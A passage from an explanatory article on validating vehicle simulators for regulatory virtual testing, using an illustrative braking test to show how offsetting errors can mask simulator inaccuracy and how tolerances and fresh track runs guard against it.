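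UN delegates are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace some physical tests in other vehicle regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain and the European Commission have proposed an approach based on Regulation 185. Delegates have not yet settled how to grade a simulator's credibility or how large the safety margins should be.

### One manoeuvre on a track and in simulation

A braking test with illustrative numbers shows how the comparison works. A manufacturer wants to use a simulator to show that its car stops at least one metre short of a stationary vehicle. The car approaches at 14 m/s (50 km/h), and a neural network decides when to brake.

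Before the test, the engineers choose three measures and a tolerance for each. They then drive the real car towards a dummy vehicle ten times, because the network's response can differ slightly from run to run. If the final gap has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, ten runs determine its average to within about 0.2 m, which is precise enough to check a tolerance of 0.5 m.

| Measure | Tolerance | Track average | Simulation average | Error | Result |
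|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the vehicle when braking starts | 0.5 m | 23.0 m | 22.0 m | 1.0 m | Fail |
| Average deceleration | 0.2 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² | 5.2 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² | Fail |
| Final gap | 0.5 m | 3.0 m | 3.2 m | 0.2 m | Pass |

The final gap looks accurate only because two errors nearly cancel. The simulated car starts braking too late but then brakes too hard. If the engineers had measured only the gap, they would have accepted the simulator.

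At 28 m/s the errors no longer cancel. Suppose the real car starts braking 84 m from the vehicle. At 4.9 m/s² it needs 80 m to stop, which leaves a gap of 4 m. The simulated car reacts later by the same amount of time as before, so it starts braking at 82 m. At 5.2 m/s² it needs only 75.4 m, which leaves 6.6 m. The simulator now overstates the gap by 2.6 m, more than five times the tolerance.

The separate measures also help the engineers find the causes. A late start suggests that the network responds differently to simulated images, or that the simulated sensors have too much delay. The excessive deceleration suggests an error in the model of the brakes or tyres.

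After correcting these models, the engineers need new track runs at both speeds. Reusing the original runs would mainly show how well they had fitted the simulator to those runs. Loosening the tolerance after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of setting one.

If the corrected simulator stays within all three tolerances, the manufacturer can use it to test many approaches between the two speeds on a dry road. The simulator could still overstate the gap by up to 0.5 m, so the manufacturer accepts a simulated run only if the car stops at least 1.5 m short. The manufacturer has to repeat the comparison for a wet road, where the car brakes less effectively and reflections change the camera images.
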